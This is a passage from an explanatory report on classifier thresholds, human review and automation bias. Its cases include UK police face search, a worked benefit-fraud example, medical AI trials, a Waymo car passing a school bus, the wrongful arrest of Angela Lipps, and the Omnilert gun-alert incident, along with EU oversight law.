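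The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads the forces lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lost only 8% of the correct matches. If real searches behaved the same way, at most 15% of them found the right person before the change. The other 41% would have returned only wrong candidates, making nearly three-quarters of the forces' leads worthless. But the forces' complaint may have been fair, because correct matches from blurred pictures can score lower than those from good photographs, and the higher threshold may have removed many of them too. The laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. Rerunning a few hundred solved cases at both settings would have shown which explanation was right.

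Raising the threshold only required someone to change a setting. The drawbacks fell on investigators, who noticed them immediately and knew whom to complain to. The people protected by the higher threshold could not complain when it was reversed, because they did not know they had ever been candidates. The data protection regulator could not speak for them either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator about the bias despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police.

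Whoever orders such a fix should therefore plan for what its users lose, as well as for the installation. For the police, that could have meant providing more staff to follow up cases without a match, or showing from old cases that most of the lost leads were wrong. The pressure for leads has grown since. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the police inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" these searches and to run one before closing any investigation that has a suitable image.

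### Two thresholds, with people deciding the middle

With a single threshold, the software treats a case just above it the same as a case far above it. With two thresholds, the software acts alone on very high and very low scores and sends the cases in between to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) works out where to place the two thresholds when people can review only a limited number of cases.

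Muric and Minton's method requires calibrated scores, which means, for example, that about 70% of all claims with a score of 0.7 must be ineligible. The expected number of errors then follows from the scores alone. Each case above the upper threshold adds (1 − score) to the expected false positives, and each case below the lower threshold adds its score to the expected false negatives. The cases between the thresholds add no errors, because Muric and Minton assume that reviewers are always right.

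Suppose the benefit agency's 100,000 claims have the following scores. The agency's current threshold is 0.1, and the four groups above it contain the same 4,540 flagged claims as before.

| Score | Claims | Ineligible | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 1,440 | 430 | 1,010 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,700 |
| Below 0.1 | 95,460 | 400 | 95,060 |

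With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the software confirms 400 flags by itself, people review 2,140 claims, and the rest continue without a check. If the reviewers are always right, the agency makes 20 wrong decisions against eligible people and misses 700 ineligible ones. With a single threshold of 0.5 and no reviewers, those figures would be 230 and 1,130.

The first 2,140 reviews therefore prevent 640 errors. Reducing the lower threshold to 0.1 adds 2,000 reviews and prevents only 300 more errors. Muric and Minton find the same diminishing returns in simulations with 10,000 cases and 900 pairs of thresholds. If the aim is to get the most decisions right, limited reviews should go to the cases with scores closest to 0.5, where one review prevents half an error on average, compared with a twentieth of an error at 0.95.

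The assumption of perfect reviewers matters a great deal. The agency's reviewers let half of the wrong flags stand, and with such reviewers the picture changes:

| Policy | Reviews | Wrong decisions against eligible people, perfect reviewers | The same, if reviewers miss half | Ineligible claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.5, no review | 0 | 230 | 230 | 1,130 |
| Two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.9 | 2,140 | 20 | 630 | 700 |
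| Two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.9 | 4,140 | 20 | 1,480 | 400 |
| One threshold at 0.1, review of every flag | 4,540 | 0 | 1,470 | 400 |

For simplicity, the reviewers in this table still confirm every correct flag. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the agency now wrongs almost three times as many eligible people as it would with no reviewers and a threshold of 0.5. Most of them had scores between 0.2 and 0.5, so the software alone, with a threshold of 0.5, would not have flagged them. The two-threshold policy wrongs fewer eligible people than the single threshold only if reviewers confirm fewer than about 17% of wrong flags.

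The best thresholds also depend on what each mistake costs. Muric and Minton leave this to later work, but with perfect reviewers it takes only two lines:

lower threshold = cost of a review ÷ cost of a missed case

upper threshold = 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrongful action)

If a review costs $40, a missed ineligible claim $400 and a wrongful suspension $2,000, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.98. An agency that takes wrongful suspensions seriously will let the software confirm almost nothing by itself. Muric and Minton's formal objective, by contrast, counts only correctly identified positive cases, so an agency could maximise it by flagging everyone. Their main results avoid this problem because they use F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision with the catch rate.

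In Muric and Minton's main simulation, the best F1 was about 0.93 when people reviewed 20% of cases. For their own system, which decides whether two records describe the same thing, they projected an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% reviewed. They had no correct answers for these records, so they calculated F1 by assuming the scores were calibrated.

Calibration protects poorly against shared faults, because a score can be right on average but wrong for one employer's former staff. If the employer's failure to report 200 departures pushes all 200 claims above 0.9, the software will wrongly confirm 220 flags instead of 20, and no person will see any of them. The agency could introduce the policy without a new model, perhaps within weeks, but it should first check the scores against verified cases, including cases from groups it has reason to worry about.

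The police already send every candidate to a person, so their system has no upper threshold, but they could still treat candidates differently depending on their scores. One operator could review candidates above 0.9. Candidates between 0.8 and 0.9 could go to two operators working separately, or appear only in investigations of serious crime. In the laboratory's test, this middle band contained the right person in about 7 of every 100 searches for people in the database. It also contained nearly all of the wrong candidates. Investigators opposed the higher threshold because it lost them leads, and this arrangement would have kept some of those leads.

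### Refusing to classify

A classifier can also decline to answer, which is known as a reject option in the research that Muric and Minton draw on. In most of that research, the classifier declines when its score indicates low confidence. This does not catch errors with high scores, such as the wrong candidates above 0.8. To prevent those, someone has to identify a category that the system handles badly and keep cases in that category away from the classifier.

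The benefit agency could use the date on the claim form to exempt everyone who lost a job in the past three months from the comparison with the tax file. The rule would take a day or so to write, and it would have spared the cleaner. But the agency would then have to check these claims by hand or leave them unchecked. If it leaves them unchecked, people with something to hide will learn to report a recent job loss.

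Refusal works less well for face searches, where the obvious category to exclude at 0.8 is Black women. An operator would have to judge the sex and ethnicity of a stranger in a blurred picture, which could introduce another error. Police would also stop using the tool in some victims' cases because of what the suspect looked like. And the rule would miss most of the errors. Suppose that 100,000 searches for people who are not in the database follow the mix of sex and ethnicity in the arrest figures that the laboratory cites. At the laboratory's rates for 0.8, about 550 searches would return a wrong candidate. About 100 of these would be searches for Black women and about 380 would be searches for Asian men, because police arrest seven times as many Asian men as Black women. The rate for Asian men (5.3%) is uncertain, since only 45 took part in the test, but the example shows that the group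 with the highest error rate need not have the most errors.

Refusal can also apply to the photographs in the database, because a person whose photograph is not there cannot become a wrong candidate. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, reports in *Facial recognition technology* (2026) that the police inspectorate found that year that forces were keeping custody photographs they should have deleted. Deleting them would protect those people without reducing the number of photographs that police may lawfully search.

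The bluntest form of refusal is to switch the system off. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its use of cameras that scan faces in the street after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. A pause immediately stops every false positive, but also every correct match.

### Retraining or replacing the model

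Retraining addresses the cause of a model's errors, which a threshold only hides, but it is slow. The benefit agency would need thousands of past claims with verified outcomes, and it cannot use its own decisions as those outcomes because they include the wrongful suspensions. For face recognition, POST mentions a proposal to train models on low-quality images and partly hidden faces, so that they work better on the pictures police have.

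A better model can leave some errors uncorrected or make them more visible. The Home Office updated the database's search program in 2021. Wilding and Boffey report that tests the following year showed seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and results that varied by ethnicity.

An organisation that buys its model can sometimes install a newer version. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the police database was using version 5.5 of Cognitec's program when version 5.9 was already available. Cognitec told the publication that its updates had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. That is a vendor's description of its own product, but testing the newer version on the laboratory's existing photographs would have been a fairly easy way to check it.

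The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) describes Idemia's algorithm, which is intended for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in 2025 and found no differences in performance between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. The Home Office planned to begin operational tests in early 2026, more than a year after police chiefs had learned of the bias, whereas the higher threshold had taken effect within weeks.

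According to CaraComp, the inspectors reported in November 2026 that the replacement algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some officers relied too heavily on possible matches. Of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% returned at least one possible match. If the inspectors counted the same way as the police chiefs, that is well above the 56% that forces had fought to keep.

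A threshold chosen for one model also can't be carried over to a new one, because the National Physical Laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms are not comparable. In the laboratory's test of Cognitec's program, a threshold of 0.6 would produce many wrong candidates. Some British police cameras that scan crowds use the same threshold, and POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts at that setting in 2024–25 were correct. Those cameras use another company's software and compare faces with a much shorter list. Police who install the Idemia algorithm will have to choose a new threshold.

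They may then face the same argument. The Home Office says the new algorithm "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation", but this does not cover what happens at other settings. Cognitec's program also had a setting with no false positives, and police chose a lower one. The next such decision may be harder to make in private, since the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for an independent body with powers to monitor how police use face recognition and to enforce standards.

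## What human review catches and what it misses

Any classifier threshold low enough to be useful will produce some wrong flags, and human review is the next chance to stop them. To do so, a reviewer needs information the classifier did not have, time to use it, the skill to interpret it, the authority to cancel a flag, and an employer who does not punish cancelling. A reviewer who lacks any one of these will usually let the flag stand. If each is present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five are present in only about 59%.

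The cleaner's reviewer lacked information, whereas advisers in Polish job centres mostly lacked time and authority. From 2014 to 2019, the centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and a person's group determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

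Australia's Robodebt scheme indirectly discouraged careful review. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared tax data with the income welfare recipients declared, and often sent debt notices based on the differences. Staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed notices without reviewing them properly.

Human review also depends on what the reviewer can do besides saying no. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) sort review arrangements by how much a person's answers can change the result. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the process or let it run. In an "endpoint action", the person makes the final choice after the software has run. In an "involved interaction", the person and the software take turns, so the person can add facts along the way. Chiodo and colleagues expect reviewers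 who can only stop the process to be especially prone to fatigue, deference and a lack of courage. A benefit reviewer who can correct the job record and rerun the comparison is better placed than one who can only stop the process.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who attributed the bias to people having limited attention and giving less of it to tasks that a machine seems to be handling. If they are right, telling reviewers to be careful will not help much.

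Skill helps reviewers catch errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

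| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. But the suggestions didn't come from a real AI product, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep using one that was wrong in 30% of cases.

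A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

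Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% of cases in the group with planted errors.

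These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the errors did harm only in the other three, the adjusted gap in those cases was about 28 points. The trial shows only that bad recommendations could still mislead physicians who had 20 hours of training. It had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no recommendations.

In a follow-up trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw two cues for checking the advice: the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating that three other AI models gave the recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher,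 though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Because the physicians received both cues together, the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light can also miss an error if the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1.

Other supporting material can make reviewers more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with an AI model that cited sources, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a cited source seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted a correct answer 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such support. But physicians who had been right resisted a wrong answer only 35% of the time with such support, compared with 92% without it.

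Support therefore raised the first rate by 43 points and lowered the second by 57. The citations may not have caused both changes, because the researchers did not assign support at random. If they did, they do more good than harm only if the AI corrects a physician's error at least 1.3 times as often as it contradicts a correct answer. A good medical model may easily meet that condition. The benefit agency's classifier probably would not, because it is wrong about most of the people it flags, so the agency's reviewers should be wary of a screen that gives persuasive reasons for each flag.

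### Rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewers are also more likely to miss things they seldom see, because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

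A reviewer of flags needs to find the wrong ones. At the benefit agency, 65% of flags are wrong. The Metropolitan Police's street cameras produced only 10 wrong alerts out of 2,077 in a year, so an officer who agreed with every alert would be right 99.5% of the time and would get almost no practice in recognising a wrong one. This is another way a better classifier can weaken the review that follows it.

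Practice can partly offset the tendency to miss rare targets. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short training periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

### Where AI support has helped

Radiologists screening for breast cancer are also looking for rare targets, since fewer than one in a hundred women who attend have cancer. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read every scan. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared this with having software decide how many radiologists would read each scan.

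The software gave each scan a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored from 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10, the highest risk. The radiologists saw the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas.

Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report that screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The share missed therefore fell by about a quarter, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI support cut reading work by 44%.

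The evidence is strong because the trial was large, randomized and part of ordinary screening, where the AI's mistakes arose naturally instead of being planted. One reservation is that finding more slow-growing cancers, some of which would never have caused trouble, raises the detection rate without reducing the number of missed cancers. Researchers count a cancer as missed if a doctor diagnoses it before the next screening. These later diagnoses were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also tested the whole arrangement together, so it does not show how often radiologists resisted a wrong AI score.

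In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Of the 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 477 (9.1%) were correct where the pathologist was wrong without it, and 32 (0.6%) were wrong where the pathologist was right without it. In 12 of those 32, the pathologist had adopted the AI's error.

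The pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in 12 of 5,264 cases, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those cases, so the rate when it was wrong was 10%. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did much worse. A hospital that bought a less accurate model should plan with the 10% figure, because its reviewers will see more wrong answers.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors worked with an AI model that gave either the first or the second opinion. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. An organisation that keeps a reviewer as a safeguard therefore needs to know how many of the system's errors the reviewer removes, which average accuracy does not measure.

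### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached from the other direction and stopped. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how the car then passed the bus while pupils were boarding.

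Three cars overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by before the agent answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped and requested help, as designers of such systems intend when it is unsure. The human agent's answer then removed the protection that stopping had provided. In March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the cause, so we don't yet know whether the agent had a poor picture, had too little time or was briefly inattentive. But the exchange has two weaknesses whatever the cause.

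One problem is that the agent has to give a single answer about whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" can mean that the agent sees no school bus or sees one with its signals off. Two separate questions would have made a mistake easier to notice.

The other is how much weight the car gave to one answer. Suppose that when a car stops and asks this question, the signals are active 90% of the time, and that agents answer wrongly in 2% of cases. (Both figures are invented.) After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

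(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

Because "No" is rarely the correct answer, an agent who is right 98% of the time is still wrong in about one of every six "No" answers. If a second agent also answered "No", the probability that the answer is wrong would fall to about 0.4%, unless something such as a blurred picture misled both. A wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" causes only a short delay, so the car could require a "No" from two agents before it moves but a "Yes" from only one to stay where it is.

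Waymo had recently fixed a different fault that led to the same danger. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces that fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that were waiting for a school bus then drove on because the software classed them as blocking it. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and declared a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

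The Austin incident took place eight weeks after that update. Either the car's own reasoning or the agent's answer can cause the failure (an OR gate in a fault tree), so correcting the first leaves the second open. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a reprint from Reuters, reports that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents the regulator identified came after the fix. The inquiry is meant to establish why but has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If remote agents played a part in many of these incidents, another update to the driving software will not be enough.

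### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on a fake card through face-search software, which returned a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. They passed the lead to Fargo police. A Fargo detective wrote that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, build and hairstyle, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, and nobody from the department contacted her before her arrest.

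Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later admitted that the photo on a fake card need not show the person who carries it. Even a perfect match could therefore lead to the wrong woman, and no threshold could have corrected this flaw in the search.

The detective's comparison was also a weak check. Face-search software picks out people who resemble the picture, so a wrong candidate will usually look right as well. Better checks were available:

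| Check | Independent of Lipps's looks? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Compare her online photos with the bank's footage | No | A detective did this before seeking the warrant |
| Run a new search with the footage | Partly | Fargo police did this in March 2026 |
| Ask West Fargo how strong its own case was | Partly | West Fargo had too little evidence to charge anyone |
| Find out where she was in April and May | Yes | Her lawyer produced bank records in December 2025 |
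| Interview her | Yes | Police did this in December 2025 |

Lipps's lawsuit alleges that even the first check should have cleared her, and lists differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the woman in the footage, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). The second check might have produced other names, since the state's analysts returned other possible suspects once they had the footage, according to Particle News' *Fargo police tighten facial recognition use after wrongful jailing from AI match*, an aggregator's summary.

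The prosecutor's office also reviewed the case before charging Lipps, but a second review helps little if the prosecutor works from the detective's file.

Police arrested Lipps on July 14, 2025, and she spent 163 days in custody. The face search may not account for all of that time, because Tennessee also held her over a probation violation. Fargo police say they learned only on December 5 that she was in a North Dakota jail. After they heard about the bank records and interviewed her, the prosecutor dropped the charges on December 23. She left jail the next day, but by then she had lost her home and her car.

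The police account changed over a few days in March 2026. The chief defended his department in WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* and said the face search had not been the only basis for the case. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* reports that he apologised the following week for the damage to public trust. He had discovered that his detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had submitted the surveillance pictures along with the card photo. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. His assistant chief conceded in FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case* that the original investigation could have been more thorough.

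Fargo had no formal policy on face search before the case, because it did not run such software itself. It now has several new rules:

- Only investigators may request a search, and a unit commander must approve it first, according to WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence*.
- Requests must go to state or federal centres, and detectives may no longer use West Fargo's software.
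- Officers should submit all images of an incident and must document each request, under Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026).

Submitting all the images addresses this mistake, since the analysts would have seen the woman in the bank as well as the photo on her card. A commander who approves a search beforehand cannot check its result. In Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), Zibolski described a more useful step, in which a supervisor reads the file before it goes to the prosecutor and suggests what else to try. That review would work best with a fixed requirement, such as one piece of evidence unrelated to the suspect's appearance. Bank records would have met that requirement, with some paperwork and a few days' delay.

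Lipps is suing the city of Fargo and the detective for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### How to measure review

An organisation can have a reviewer sign off every case and still not know whether review has any effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also distinguish people who check single cases from those who monitor the combined results over days or weeks and need numbers to do so.

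The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers cancel. It means little by itself. The benefit agency's reviewers cancel 1,470 of 4,540 flags, or 32%. Reviewers who cancelled 32% of flags at random would have the same rate:

| | The agency's reviewers | Random cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags cancelled (of 2,940) | 1,470 | 952 |
| Correct flags cancelled (of 1,600) | 0 | 518 |
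| Override rate | 32% | 32% |

The override rate is more useful alongside an estimate of how many flags are wrong, which could come, for example, from thoroughly investigating a random sample. If about 2,940 flags are wrong and reviewers cancelled only 1,470, at least 1,470 wrong flags got through. An override rate of 1% would be alarming at this agency but reasonable for the Metropolitan Police's cameras.

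Time per case can show that a check did not happen. If phoning an employer takes ten minutes and the typical review lasts two, most reviewers are not phoning. A long review does not show that the check happened, because the reviewer may have left the file open during a break. A log of whether the reviewer opened a second source is better evidence. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 4,540 flags would take about 757 hours, or roughly five months' work for one person.

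The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to place known-wrong cases in the queue and count how many they find. Airport X-ray software does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into images of real luggage. The benefit agency could use old claims that it wrongly flagged and later corrected, with new names and dates. It must mark these test cases in its software so that no real claimant gets a letter, without letting reviewers tell them apart from real claims.

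Small samples give only rough estimates of how often reviewers miss wrong flags. If reviewers miss 10 of 20 test cases, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If they miss 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. The agency needs roughly 90 test cases from each of two groups of claimants to have a good chance of noticing that reviewers miss 70% of wrong flags in one group and 50% in the other. Test cases also make wrong flags less rare, and reviewers who learn the answer straight away get the practice that helped Wolfe's volunteers.

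This method tends to test reviewers on the easier mistakes, because the agency only knows about old mistakes that someone noticed. Reviewers may catch 80% of these and still miss nearly every case like the cleaner's, in which the screen shows nothing wrong. To find those cases, the agency has to pick some confirmed flags at random and have someone investigate them from scratch, including by phoning employers.

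The agency can also test whether reviewers defer to the classifier by giving the same claims to two groups, showing the flag to only one, and comparing their decisions. If the group that sees the flag makes many more decisions that match wrong flags, its reviewers are deferring to the classifier. The agency can then have reviewers record their own view before they see the flag, which takes more time but requires no new software.

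### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties on human oversight. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, which include many of those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

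These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act has a stricter rule for software that identifies people from a distance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule might not have helped in a case like Lipps's, because two people who compare the same photos can make the same mistake. EU or national law can exempt the police from the rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

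The Act would not apply to the cleaner's case, because it does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, does cover such software. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, all of which require safeguards.

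The reach of Article 22 depends heavily on the word "solely". Chiodo and colleagues criticise both laws for treating human involvement too simply, when reviewers' power to change decisions varies so much. The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender who receives it draws strongly on it. A bank employee's signature therefore does not take a case outside Article 22 if the employee just follows the score.

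## Stopping or reversing the action at the output stage

Once a reviewer has confirmed a wrong flag, the organisation may not know about the error. Most safeguards at the output stage can still limit the harm, because they don't require anyone to spot it. A waiting period, for example, applies to every case, so it gives the facts time to come out but also slows correct actions.

### Asking the person first

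The person affected often knows the missing fact, as the cleaner did. They can answer "Do you still work for this employer?" in a minute, but if asked to prove their eligibility, they may end up looking for papers they no longer have.

A missing reply is weak evidence that a person is ineligible. In the running example, 27% of the people who do not prove their eligibility in time are eligible. An agency should therefore check that its question arrived, perhaps with a phone call, before it treats a missing reply as an answer.

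Asking the person first is unsuitable when the question would warn someone who could then move money or destroy evidence. It also fails when the person cannot reply, for example because they are ill. Acting first and asking afterwards protects people much less, because they have to find proof while already without whatever the decision took away. The British child benefit checks worked in that order, and some US states acted on flags against registered voters before checking the flags.

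### Delaying the action

A delay is worth its cost if

wrongful actions prevented × harm of each > correct actions delayed × cost of waiting for each

Suppose the benefit agency gives people two more weeks to reply, and a third of the 588 wrongly suspended claimants (196 people) use the time to find proof. The 1,600 ineligible claimants meanwhile collect about $400 more each, or $640,000, so each wrongful suspension prevented costs about $3,265. If a wrongful suspension does $2,000 worth of harm, as in the earlier example, the delay is worth it only if the agency later recovers at least about 40% of the $640,000.

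The extra time also has to give someone a chance to correct the error. Two more weeks would not have helped the cleaner, because the letter had gone to her old address.

Delay can be dangerous when a flag may mean a fire, a heart attack or a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old fatally shot another student and himself at a Nashville high school. Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reports that Omnilert, the school's gun detection program, missed the weapon because of where the cameras were. A school may not have two minutes to spare after a true alert, so its safeguards must work within seconds or run while help is on the way.

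### How a cancelled alert brought police to Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses the same program. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that trained safety department staff review each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, they notify the police. Principals and some other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

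On October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating chips with teammates outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The district gives this timeline:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert issued an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two district safety officials and a school safety facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal, who had not seen the cancellation, reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local precinct.
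- **7:23 p.m.** The first police officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Allen had no gun, but police pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him. Four teenagers sued the school system, the county and Omnilert in November 2026. The Lawyers' Committee (2026), a civil rights group that represents them, says that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. According to its page about the case, *Omnilert*, the complaint alleges that police handcuffed and searched all four, and that Omnilert's own reviewers had missed the error before the district saw it.

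Three people in the district's review corrected the classifier's mistake within two minutes, but their cancellation did not block a second route to the police, through the principal and the resource officer. The Baltimore Banner reported that school officials and the company said the technology had worked as intended. In a narrow sense they were right, because a program that leaves the decision to reviewers will raise some alerts that they cancel.

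### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and found that 15 people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. So some people in the department that sent the officers already knew of the alert, and one of its facilitators had helped to cancel it.

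The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. According to the inspector general, someone using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand could overlook the cancellation text. The principal noticed it only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

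Investigators heard that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but nobody gave the investigators attendance logs. The district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and provided no individual training. Even its spokesperson seemed unsure of the rule, and first told The Baltimore Banner that the principal had followed protocol. The district later said administrators should work directly with its central security staff.

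Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police. If the alert did give a 90% probability, the principal had good reason to worry, but the number was probably misleading. A score of 90% could mean a 90% chance of a gun only if no more than about one alert in 90 scored that high.

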